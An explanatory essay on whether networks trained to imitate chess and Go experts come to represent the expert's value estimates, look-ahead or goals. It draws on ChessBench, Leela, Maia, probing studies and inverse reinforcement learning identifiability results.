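# Does Imitating a Goal-Directed Expert Make a Network Represent the Expert's Goals? Evidence from Board Games

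## What is being asked, and of which networks?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour by reproducing an expert's examples. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. In behavioural cloning, the learner sees a situation and what the expert did in it, and adjusts until it would do the same. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner tries to infer the hidden objective behind the expert's choices. Cloning has long been used in board games. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a network that had learned to copy human moves.

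A chess engine, a program that plays chess, picks its moves because they lead to wins. A network that clones the engine learns only from millions of positions, each paired with the engine's move. Its training includes no definition of winning and no reward for winning, but such networks can still play very well. The question is whether a network trained only to match moves also comes to represent what the moves were for. That might be an estimate of who is winning, a calculation of what comes next, or a representation of winning as the goal.

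The answer depends a good deal on the network, because several of the best-studied ones learned from more than moves.

### Positions, policies, values and search

A position is the arrangement of pieces on the board, plus whose turn it is and a few facts such as whether castling is still allowed. A move here means one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. A policy is a function that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The value of a position is the expected result of the game for the player whose turn it is, and an action-value is the expected result for that player after a particular move.

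Engines usually express value in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, converted the scores of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, into win percentages with a standard formula:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn comes out at about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns at about 75%.

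Search means explicitly working through future positions before choosing a move. The engine tries a move, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and scores the positions where it stops. Stockfish does this very fast over a large tree. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to promising moves more often than to others and then plays the move it has visited most. A network can also play without search by producing move probabilities in a single pass and taking the most probable move.

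Elo is a rating scale for playing strength. According to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. A rating is meaningful only within one pool of opponents. For example, on the chess site Lichess, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans.

### What the clone learns from

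Ruoss and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, and the move with the highest value became the expert's move (they broke ties arbitrarily). A network trained by behavioural cloning on this data minimises one quantity:

loss = −log P(expert's move | position)

P is the probability that the network gives to the expert's move. The loss is about 0.11 when P is 0.9, about 0.69 when P is 0.5, and about 4.6 when P is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

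The formula does not include the result of the game. Suppose the network puts 60% on Stockfish's move and 40% on some other move. The loss is the same whether the other move is nearly as good or gives away the queen. Stockfish computed how much worse each alternative was, but the cloned network never receives those numbers.

Training a network to predict a strong player's moves leaves open what the network contains afterward. Predicting those moves in unfamiliar positions is hard, and one good way to do it may be to work out which moves win. Some representation of winning could then appear as a by-product, because it lowers the loss. Alternatively, the network could rely on a very large collection of local patterns, each a decent predictor of expert play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the knight fork as an example.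 A network might favour this double attack because of its geometry on the current board, without considering what happens next. We cannot tell from the loss alone which of the two a network has learned.

When the expert is human, matching the expert's moves and trying to win more often require different moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of ordinary Lichess players. The paper contrasts this task with the usual one in computer chess, which is to find the move one should play. In its tests, the Stockfish versions matched the human move at most about 41% of the time, while the best Maia networks matched it over 52% of the time. Imitating a fallible player well requires reproducing the player's mistakes, which a program that only tries to win would avoid.

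### Three claims, and what would support them

"The network has learned the expert's goal" can mean at least three things, which need different amounts of evidence. The weakest claim is that the network encodes a value estimate. A stronger claim is that it performs look-ahead, representing future moves internally and using them to choose the present one. The strongest is that it has a goal representation, an internal state that stands for the outcome sought and that, if changed, redirects choices toward another outcome. A stronger claim may not imply the weaker ones, since a network might conceivably have a goal and pursue it without looking ahead.

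The same three tests apply to each claim. Can a researcher decode the quantity from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers? Does the network use the quantity causally, so that changing it changes the move? Does the representation generalise beyond the training distribution, or let a researcher redirect the network predictably?

Decoding a value estimate means reading off from the network who is winning. The side with more pieces usually wins, so piece count alone can often predict the winner, and a successful readout has to be more accurate than a prediction made directly from the board. Causal use is a stricter test, because a network could track who is winning only to predict how experts change their style when they are losing. If the estimate guides the choice of move, raising the internal value attached to one candidate move should make the network more likely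 to play it. To generalise, the estimate should stay accurate in odd positions that no expert game would reach.

If a network looks ahead, its activations must contain information about a later move in the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The network might not use that information, however. The causal test is to disturb the representation of the later move and see whether the present move loses probability. A test of generalisation would change the board so that the planned continuation no longer works, and check whether the network also drops the first move of the plan. Jenner and colleagues distinguish looking ahead along a single line from comparing several lines, and use "search" only for the second, so evidence that a network looks ahead along one line does not establish that it searches.

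Unlike the other two claims, the goal claim concerns something that hardly varies in ordinary game records, where nearly every player is trying to win. A researcher cannot train a readout for a quantity that never varies, so decoding a goal requires data from players with different aims, such as players who are trying to lose. The evidence for the goal claim therefore has to come mostly from redirection. A convincing result would be that changing one internal state makes the network pursue a draw or a loss as skillfully as it previously pursued a win. Making the network play badly is not enough, because almost any damage does that.

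### The tools

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations and so can compute little themselves. Their accuracy still needs to be compared with a baseline. Karvonen's best probe identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time in a trained network, while a probe on the same network with random weights was correct 74.7% of the time.

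In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two positions that differ slightly, perhaps by one piece. The researcher then copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the activation carried information the output depends on.

Ablation means removing a component or connection, often by setting it to zero, and measuring how much worse the output gets. It needs a comparison too, usually removing similar parts elsewhere in the network, because general damage also makes play worse.

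Steering adds a chosen direction, scaled to some strength, to a network's activations to push its behaviour a particular way. Karvonen used it to delete a piece from a network's internal representation of the board without changing the input. Afterwards, up to 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41% when there was no intervention.

The logit lens applies the network's final output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted it to Leela. To check that the intermediate readouts were meaningful, they used them to play chess and found that playing strength rose with layer depth.

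### The networks and their training targets

The best-known evidence comes from a handful of networks. ChessBench has three variants with the same kind of network body but different training targets. Karvonen trained the language model Chess-GPT on the written records of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time, with no other information about the rules. He modeled this work on Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest member of the Maia family.

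| Network | Whose play it learns from | What it learns to predict | Evaluations or results among the targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, best move | Stockfish 16 | Stockfish's chosen move | No |
| ChessBench, state-value | Stockfish 16 | Win percentage of the position | Yes, evaluations only |
| ChessBench, action-value | Stockfish 16 | Win percentage after each legal move | Yes, evaluations only |
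| Leela Chess Zero (the version in most studies here) | An earlier Leela network with search | Share of search visits per move; game result; number of moves left | Yes, results |
| Maia | Lichess players, one network per rating band | Human move; game result | Yes, results, with equal weight |
| Maia-2 | Lichess players of all ratings | Human move; legal moves and details of the move; game result | Yes, results, with equal weight |
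| Maia-3 | Lichess players of all ratings | Human move; game result | Yes, results, with a weight of 0.1 |
| Chess-GPT | Lichess players | Next character of the game record | No |
| Othello-GPT, synthetic games | Nobody: random legal moves | Next move in the sequence | No |
| Othello-GPT, human games | Online players | Next move in the sequence | No |

The Maia networks in the table were trained to predict game results as well as human moves. All three papers describe separate output layers for the two tasks, a value head for the result and a policy head for the move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weighted the two losses equally and fed both heads from one shared stack of layers. Tang and colleagues kept the value head and added a third head for details such as which piece moves and whether it gives check. Monroe and colleagues cut the weight of the value loss to a tenth, which weakens its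 influence on the shared layers but does not remove it. The original Maia chooses its moves using only the policy head, but the shared layers beneath it were also trained on game results.

This matters when probing a Maia network. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from Maia-2's internal activations, and the probes did better when the network was given a higher skill level as input. The result is informative about Maia-2, but it cannot show that copying human moves teaches a network to judge who is winning, because Maia-2 was also trained directly to do so.

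ChessBench's action-value network has a different problem, which is that the preference for winning is in code outside the network. The network predicts a win percentage for each legal move, and a line of code picks the highest. If someone changed that line to pick the lowest, the program would play to lose. The state-value variant works similarly, with code that selects the move leading to the worst position for the opponent. Only the best-move variant has outside code that just takes the most probable move, so any preference for winning has to come from the network. The action-value network also trains on far more labels, about 15.3 billion against some 530 million for the best-move network, or roughly 29 per position instead of one. ChessBench's headline results for playing strength come from the action-value networks.

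Othello-GPT has another limitation. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues could edit the internal board of the version trained on 16 million random games, but had poor results with the version trained on 132,921 human games. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small. Random play involves no expert and no goal to learn, so the success with synthetic games shows that a move predictor can reconstruct the state of the board, but not whether it can represent a player's goals.

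The best-move ChessBench network and Chess-GPT are therefore the cleanest chess cases. Chess-GPT's task is harder because it receives only the game record and must infer where the pieces are.

### Why Leela is a mixed case

Much of the detailed work on the internals of chess networks studies Leela, which is in one respect a good example of imitation. Jenner and colleagues note that the version they study learned by supervised training on searches run by an earlier model. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the policy head is trained to predict the share of visits that Monte Carlo tree search gave each legal move in the current position. The network therefore learns to reproduce, in one pass and without search, the choices of a stronger player made up of an earlier network plus search.

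But the value head learns from the final results of those games, and a further head learns how many moves remain. All three heads take their input from the same 15-layer body, and each training step updates these shared layers using the errors from every head. The body must therefore carry usable information about who is winning. Finding that information with a probe is no evidence of what imitation does by itself, because training the value head directly requires it.

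Removing the value head would not make Leela a plain copier of moves either, because value also enters through the policy target. At each step of the search, Leela follows the move *a* in position *s* that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average of the evaluations found so far below that move, P is the probability from the policy head, N is the number of visits the move has already had, and c sets how much the search explores. A move with a high Q gets more visits, so the visit shares that the policy head copies partly reflect how good the search found each move to be. The best-move target in ChessBench identifies only the top move, while Leela's target also contains information about the runners-up.

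A controlled comparison would train the same network body twice on the same positions, once with the value head and once without, using single moves as the policy target both times. Without that comparison, a finding in Leela can show that a network of this kind contains some mechanism, but not that imitation produced it. This problem affects the look-ahead findings somewhat less than the findings about value, since none of Leela's targets specifies the moves that follow the current one. Still, learning to predict game results might well encourage a network to look ahead, and the policy target itself comes from a search that looked ahead.

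## Can an expert's moves reveal what the expert wants?

If cloning worked perfectly, a network would give every move in every position the same probability as the expert does. It would then score as well as the expert against the same opponents, because the result of a game depends only on the moves. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, work out when cloning is enough to match an expert's performance.

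Assuming a perfect clone removes the problems of limited data and imperfect training. The remaining question is how much anyone could work out about an expert's values and goals from a complete record of its choices.

### What the choice of move gives away

An expert may usually play the best move but sometimes play a slightly worse one. A standard model of this behavior gives each move a probability proportional to exp(Q/t), where Q is the move's action-value, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and t is a temperature. The expert nearly always picks the best move at a low temperature and picks almost at random at a high one.

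Suppose three legal moves have values of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.30, and the temperature is 0.1. Then exp(7) is about 1,097, exp(6.5) about 665 and exp(3) about 20. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 61.5%, 37.3% and 1.1%.

An observer who knows the temperature can run this backwards. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the first two probabilities is 0.5, and multiplying by 0.1 returns the difference in value, 0.05. The same calculation for the first and third moves returns 0.40. But the observer cannot get any further, because a second position with higher values produces the same probabilities:

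| Move | Value, position 1 | Value, position 2 | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 61.5% |
| B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 37.3% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.1% |

Adding 0.20 to every move's value multiplies every exp(Q/t) by the same factor, which cancels in the division. So, for a known temperature, the move probabilities determine the differences in value between moves, but not who is winning.

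The limits of the scale provide a little information about how much the moves are worth. Since no move can be worth less than 0, a gap of 0.40 between the best and worst moves means that the best is worth at least 0.40. But the limits don't help when the moves are about equally good, because an expert who spreads its choices evenly could be in a position where every move wins or one where every move loses.

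If the observer does not know the temperature, the differences between the values are uncertain too. Values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 at a temperature of 0.2 also give 61.5%, 37.3% and 1.1%, although the differences are twice as large.

ChessBench's best-move labels contain even less information, because they record only Stockfish's top move. Three moves valued at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.30 produce the same label as three valued at 0.70, 0.02 and 0.01. A network that trains on millions of labels may recover some of the missing differences. When two moves are nearly equal, small details decide which one Stockfish picks, so the network does best to split its probability between them. But the split reflects the network's uncertainty about Stockfish's choice, which need not match how much worse the other move is. Only measurement can show how well a clone ranks the moves Stockfish did not choose.

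### Many goals fit the same play

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer goals from behaviour. They describe a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state, and they usually assume that the expert tries to maximise the total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They identified degeneracy as a key issue, because a large set of rewards fits the same policy. In the extreme case, a constant reward fits any play because it makes every move equally good.

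Osa and colleagues call the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed and describe how different methods choose a single answer. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. Many later methods use the maximum entropy principle, which picks the most spread-out distribution of behaviour consistent with the demonstrations. These are sensible ways to choose among the rewards that fit, but they add an assumption that does not come from the observed behaviour.

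How much is missing? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered this exactly for experts who follow the exp(Q/t) rule. (In their model the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, and the weight on that bonus plays the part of the temperature.) Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and pick any number v(s) you like for each state s. Then the reward

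f(s,a) = t · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next states)

makes π optimal and makes v its value function. The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. An observer could therefore know the policy perfectly, declare any position won or lost, and still find a reward that agrees.

With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one unknown per state, as in the three-move example.

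Some of this freedom is harmless. In reward shaping, a designer assigns a score to each state and adds any change in that score to the agent's reward. If the score is a chess player's lead in material, winning a rook adds five points, but any remaining lead is subtracted when the game ends (taking γ as 1 and scoring finished games as zero). These additions sum to the same total however the game goes, so they cannot affect which moves are best. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Ng and others that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so it would make no practical difference whether a chess player had the shaped reward or the original one.

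Other alternative rewards would lead to different play if the rules changed. Consider a reward of 1 for playing the move Stockfish would play under ordinary rules, and 0 for anything else. This fits Stockfish's games as well as wanting to win does. But if the rules changed so that the player who gives checkmate loses, a player who wanted to win would stop giving checkmate, while one who wanted to match the old Stockfish would carry on. The matching reward is also uncomfortably close to what the cloning loss measures.

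Watching an expert in more than one environment can distinguish between such rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward together identify that reward up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition rules. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea. Ordinary chess records lack this variety because all the games follow one set of rules.

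It also helps to know what form the reward takes. If we assume that only the end of the game matters to the expert, positions one move from the end are very informative. An expert who gives checkmate whenever it can presumably wants to give checkmate, though this inference depends on the expert being good at getting what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a policy into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Stockfish's moves could therefore come from a player with no preferences who makes them by rote, a player who enjoys each move for its own sake and never thinks beyond it, or a player who wants to lose and is wrong in every position about how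 to do it. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because we still would not know how the planner connects the reward to the new behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out degenerate ones such as the rote player. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Degenerate explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because a few extra instructions can build them from the policy itself. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the explanation that a player wants to win and knows how is about as simple as the explanation that the player wants to lose and is perfectly wrong about how to do it. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and what counts as reasonable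 is an open problem.

The argument also has less force for a chess engine than for humans, its original subject. A sensible account of a person is long because it has to list many biases. For a perfect chess player, the shortest program that outputs all its moves may well be the rules of chess plus an instruction to search for wins, in which case the "rote" explanation is short only because it includes the goal.

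Stockfish's code is public, so nobody needs to infer its goal from its moves. These results still matter here because the cloning loss depends only on moves. If two internal mechanisms produce the same moves throughout the training data, the loss is the same for both. Which one develops depends on the network's architecture and on what is easy for it to learn.

### Getting the value back by playing games out

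The ambiguity about who is winning is easier to resolve than the ambiguity about goals, because anyone who knows the rules of chess knows what counts as a win. Cao and colleagues use the standard definition of a policy's value, which is the average total reward an agent collects when it starts in a given state and follows the policy from there. In chess this translates directly into a procedure:

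1. Set up the position and let the clone play both sides, drawing each move from its probabilities.
2. Continue until the rules end the game, and record the result.
3. Repeat many times and take the average.

This distinguishes the two positions in the table. If the expert plays move A and then plays both sides of 1,000 games from there, the side that played A should score about 700 points in the first position and about 900 in the second. We can work out who is winning from the rules and the move probabilities in all the later positions, but not from the probabilities in one position alone.

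The procedure is slow. The average over 100 games has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes 10,000 games. If each game lasts another 80 moves, evaluating a single position that precisely requires running the network 800,000 times.

It also differs slightly from an engine's evaluation because it measures how the position turns out when the clone plays itself. If the clone cannot win a technically won endgame, the average will be too low. A real clone's small errors also add up. Osa and colleagues describe how an early mistake can take a learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, which it has not been trained to handle. Playing a game to the end gives the clone many chances to make such a mistake.

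Does this mean that a perfect clone must contain an estimate of who is winning? It does not.

The same recorded games could also be used to estimate the chance that White castles, or that the last pawn on the board is Black's, but this wouldn't show that the network estimates either one. The person running the games chooses how to score them. If delivering checkmate counted as a loss, the same games could be used to estimate the chance of losing. A policy and the rules can therefore determine a value that the network never computes when it chooses a move.

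Probes are informative even though the value is recoverable in principle. A linear probe cannot play games out, so if its prediction from the network's activations is more accurate than a prediction based only on the board, the network has already done much of the computation.

### Why a clone might contain a goal anyway

A network may learn more than the expert's moves because it has to compress them. Chess has far more positions than any network could memorise, so a good clone needs some compact way to produce the right moves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task involves planning. The difference is extreme in chess, because one sentence can define checkmate. If training favours compact solutions, the network might learn the goal and a method for pursuing it.

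A goal that is short to describe can still take a lot of computation to turn into moves. A player who knows that checkmate wins still has to work out what to play on move 12. Stockfish does this by searching, but a network has only a fixed number of layers in which to do anything similar. Compression may instead favour quantities that take little computation and are useful in many positions, such as whether a king is safe or which side is ahead. If so, it would be some reason to expect the network to represent a goal, but a stronger reason to expect something like a value estimate.

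Judging moves by whether they lead to a win would also help in unusual positions where familiar patterns mislead, but training rewards this ability only if the data contains enough of those positions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give the most rigorous argument on this side in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

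Their agent receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability of success. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

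For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate models.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of leading to a certain state, and this chance is unknown to the researcher. The researcher asks the agent to try the action 100 times and aim to reach that state either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move must show which option it is pursuing. For small k, a competent agent chooses "more than k", and once k passes about 30, it switches to "at most k". The researcher can therefore estimate the 30% from the switching point without looking inside the agent.

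Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly see.

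The theorem does not cover a chess clone, because the clone has no input for a goal. A user cannot instruct the best-move ChessBench network to lose, or to get a knight to a particular corner, and so cannot give it the choices on which the proof depends. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, but in chess a pawn can never move backwards and a finished game does not resume.

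The theorem takes the goal as given, so even if it did apply to a chess clone, it could show at most that the clone's play encodes how the game responds to moves, not what the expert wants. Richens and colleagues compare three problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method finds a world model from a policy and a goal. They also say that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

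They also prove an exception: an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action need not encode any transition probabilities. The comparison with cloning is loose but suggestive, because the loss scores each predicted move separately. This makes the clone's task short-sighted, though the moves it copies come from an expert that looks far ahead.

A defender of internal goals could answer that chess positions vary widely. Attacking a castled king and promoting a pawn in an endgame demand different skills, so a player with one final goal still faces thousands of different tasks. This is plausible, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers some support by showing that an agent must have certain internal structure to perform well on average across structured families of prediction tasks. But the agent needs only the structure that those tasks test,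 and tasks that all share one final goal don't test whether it could pursue another.

### How one fixed goal could disappear into habits

A navigation program normally lets the user set the destination. Suppose every user drives to the same airport. The programmer could then replace the program with a list of instructions, one for each junction, such as "turn left here". Drivers would still reach the airport from anywhere in the city, but the list would not mention the airport. Sending drivers somewhere else would mean rewriting the list.

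A chess clone could be like this list. The players in its training data always have the same goal, so it can learn which moves serve that goal in each kind of position without representing the goal separately. It might compute threats, material and likely continuations, and still have no single internal state that a researcher could change to make it play for a loss. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* claims more generally that an agent's internals need not fully encode its goal.

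 In that 2025 paper's example, a mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, examines Garrabrant's question of whether behaving like an agent requires being built like one. "Built like an agent" means, roughly, having a model of the world and a goal, and searching for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. A giant lookup table could list a strong move for every chess position without containing any of these parts, but perhaps only an agent could fill in the table well. A more careful version of the requirement therefore allows the agent-like structure to be either in the program itself or somewhere in the history that produced it.

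A clone of Stockfish satisfies the careful version of the claim through its training history alone, because Stockfish has the rules, a preference for winning and a search, and it produced every label in the training data. The claim would hold even if the network had learned nothing but habits, so we cannot use it to infer what the network contains. It is also far from proven. Altair writes that the problem has no theorem yet, or even a conjecture precise enough to try to prove.

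The arguments for habits apply much more strongly to the goal than to value or look-ahead. The winning side and the best replies change from one position to the next, so a network that computes them may predict the expert's moves better. The goal never varies, so storing it in a form that a researcher could change would not improve the network's predictions on the training data. The three-move example also suggests that, to match the expert's choices, a clone needs to estimate how good the moves are relative to one another. It needs to estimate the overall value of the position only if the expert plays differently when ahead or behind.

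## How well can a network play by imitation, without search?

Researchers first got strong play from move prediction alone in Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. Earlier move predictors had lost to GNU Go, a free Go program. Clark and Storkey (*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, 2014) trained a network that predicted up to 44.4% of expert moves and consistently beat GNU Go. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014) trained a 12-layer network on 160,000 games from an online Go server. It predicted 55% of expert moves and won 97% of its games against GNU Go. It also played about as well as Pachi, a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, when Pachi ran 10,000 simulated games per move, but won 11% of games when Pachi ran 100,000. Tian and Zhu (2015),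 who extended this work, described the approach as pure pattern-matching. Silver, Huang and colleagues (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016) trained AlphaGo's first network on 30 million positions, and it predicted 57% of expert moves. A version they trained further on game results beat the original network more than 80% of the time.

In these experiments, small gains in prediction brought large gains in play. Maddison and colleagues' three-layer network predicted 37.5% of expert moves and won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, while their 12-layer network predicted 55.2% and won 97.2%. But strength depends on more than prediction accuracy. A strong amateur who co-wrote the paper predicted about 52% of the moves, slightly fewer than the best network, and beat GNU Go every time. The network also had a little help looking ahead, because one of its inputs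 marked moves that start a successful ladder, a forced capture that can run across the whole board. Maddison and colleagues found that this input made only a small difference.

### Three ways to turn predictions into moves

The Go networks copied people. In ChessBench, people supplied only the positions, and Stockfish supplied all the labels. Ruoss and colleagues estimate that a single copy of Stockfish would need about 8,864 days to compute the action-values.

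The networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They receive each position as a string of 77 characters that gives the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights and a few counters, but not the earlier moves. The two value networks divide the range of win percentages from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and give each bin a probability. Their estimate is the average over the bins, weighted by those probabilities.

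To choose a move, the program runs a value network once for every legal move. The action-value network receives the current position and the move, while the state-value network receives the position after the move. The best-move network runs only once and assigns a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that can occur in chess.

The program discards illegal moves in all three cases. Without this filter, the cloned network's first choice was still legal in 99.5% of test positions, compared with 0.5% for the action-value network, which plays better but learned less about the rules in this respect. The action-value network's training included no illegal moves, so its estimates for them are meaningless.

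### How strong the largest network is

The largest ChessBench network has 270 million parameters and learned from action-values. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among their networks, Stockfish, Leela and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method Leela reproduces. They also gave every player 10,000 Lichess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found the entire sequence of moves.

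| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench action-value, 270M parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy head | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy head | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
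| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The network failed about 460 of the 10,000 puzzles, and its teacher failed about 20. The teacher's rating is 412 Elo points higher, so it should score around 91% in a match between them. Search helps Leela even more, with 400 simulations adding 566 points to the rating of its policy head alone. These comparisons are rough because the engines differ in their training and also receive the game history, which the ChessBench networks do not.

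The teacher was also weaker than Stockfish can be, because Ruoss and colleagues made it spend equal time on every legal move, including hopeless ones. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it had about the same total time and could divide it freely.

The network's most widely quoted rating is 2895, from 174 games of blitz (chess with a few minutes per player) against humans on Lichess. Its teacher was rated 2713, but against bots. The student's rating against bots is almost 600 points lower than its rating against humans, so it did not surpass the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the student's lower rating against bots. Humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to make mistakes. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two rating scales may have diverged. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which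 bots punish more reliably.

Strong players who studied the games found support for the last explanation. They described the network's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that give the opponent difficult decisions. They also found that most of its losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder. A human with seconds to think may miss the refutation of an unsound sacrifice, but an engine that searches will usually find it.

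On Lichess, the program also used some search. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish checked the scores and chose among them, because otherwise the program sometimes failed to finish won games.

### What changes with the training target

The 270M network learned from evaluations, so we can't use its results to judge how well a network plays by cloning alone. The evidence for that comes from a smaller experiment, in which Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter network on each of the three targets, using positions from 1 million games.

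| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreed with Stockfish's best move | Rank correlation with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State-value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

The clone found Stockfish's move almost as often as the state-value network did, but solved far fewer puzzles. Puzzles are harder than typical positions, and a single wrong move in the sequence fails the whole puzzle.

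The last column, Kendall's tau, helps show how well a clone ranks the moves that Stockfish did not choose, a question raised in the previous section. Tau is the share of pairs of legal moves in a position that the network and Stockfish put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, the clone's score of 0.116 means that it ordered about 56% of pairs as Stockfish did, against 63% for the action-value network. So the clone learned a little about the relative merits of the other moves, though no label compared them. Even the action-value network's score is low, possibly because many legal moves are almost equally good or bad.

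The comparison was uneven, because a million games yield about 1.6 billion action-values but only 55 million best moves or state-values. Ruoss and colleagues therefore trained the three networks again on 40 million labels each. They played the networks against one another in two tournaments and set the clone's rating to zero in both:

| Training target | Elo with the same number of games | Elo with the same number of labels |
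|---|---|---|
| Action-value | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 0 | 0 |

With equal data, the action-value network lost its whole advantage over the state-value network and about half its advantage over the clone. The clone was still about 250 points behind both, which corresponds to scoring about 19% against them. The extra labels therefore explain why action-values beat state-values, but not why cloning is the weakest.

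Ruoss and colleagues think the gap comes mainly from information missing from the clone's labels. They suspect that training a network on the expert's full distribution over moves would largely close it, but they did not test this.

A rough calculation suggests that the amount of information per label may not fully explain the 264-point Elo difference. With 30 legal moves, naming the best one conveys at most about 4.9 bits, and naming one of 128 value bins conveys at most 7. The true amounts are smaller. The state-value label probably does carry more information, but the Elo difference is large for an advantage of that size.

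### Trying every legal move

Another possible cause is that the clone runs its network once to choose a move, while the value players run theirs roughly 30 times. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on training chess networks to play without search, describes ChessBench's method as "a one-ply value lookup over the legal children", meaning the positions one move away.

 

For the state-value player, this amounts to a search one move deep. The program uses the rules of chess to generate all the possible next positions, and the network only has to evaluate them. If a knight move creates a fork, the state-value network receives a board with the fork on it. The clone receives the board before the move and has to work out in a single pass that the fork is available and better than the alternatives.

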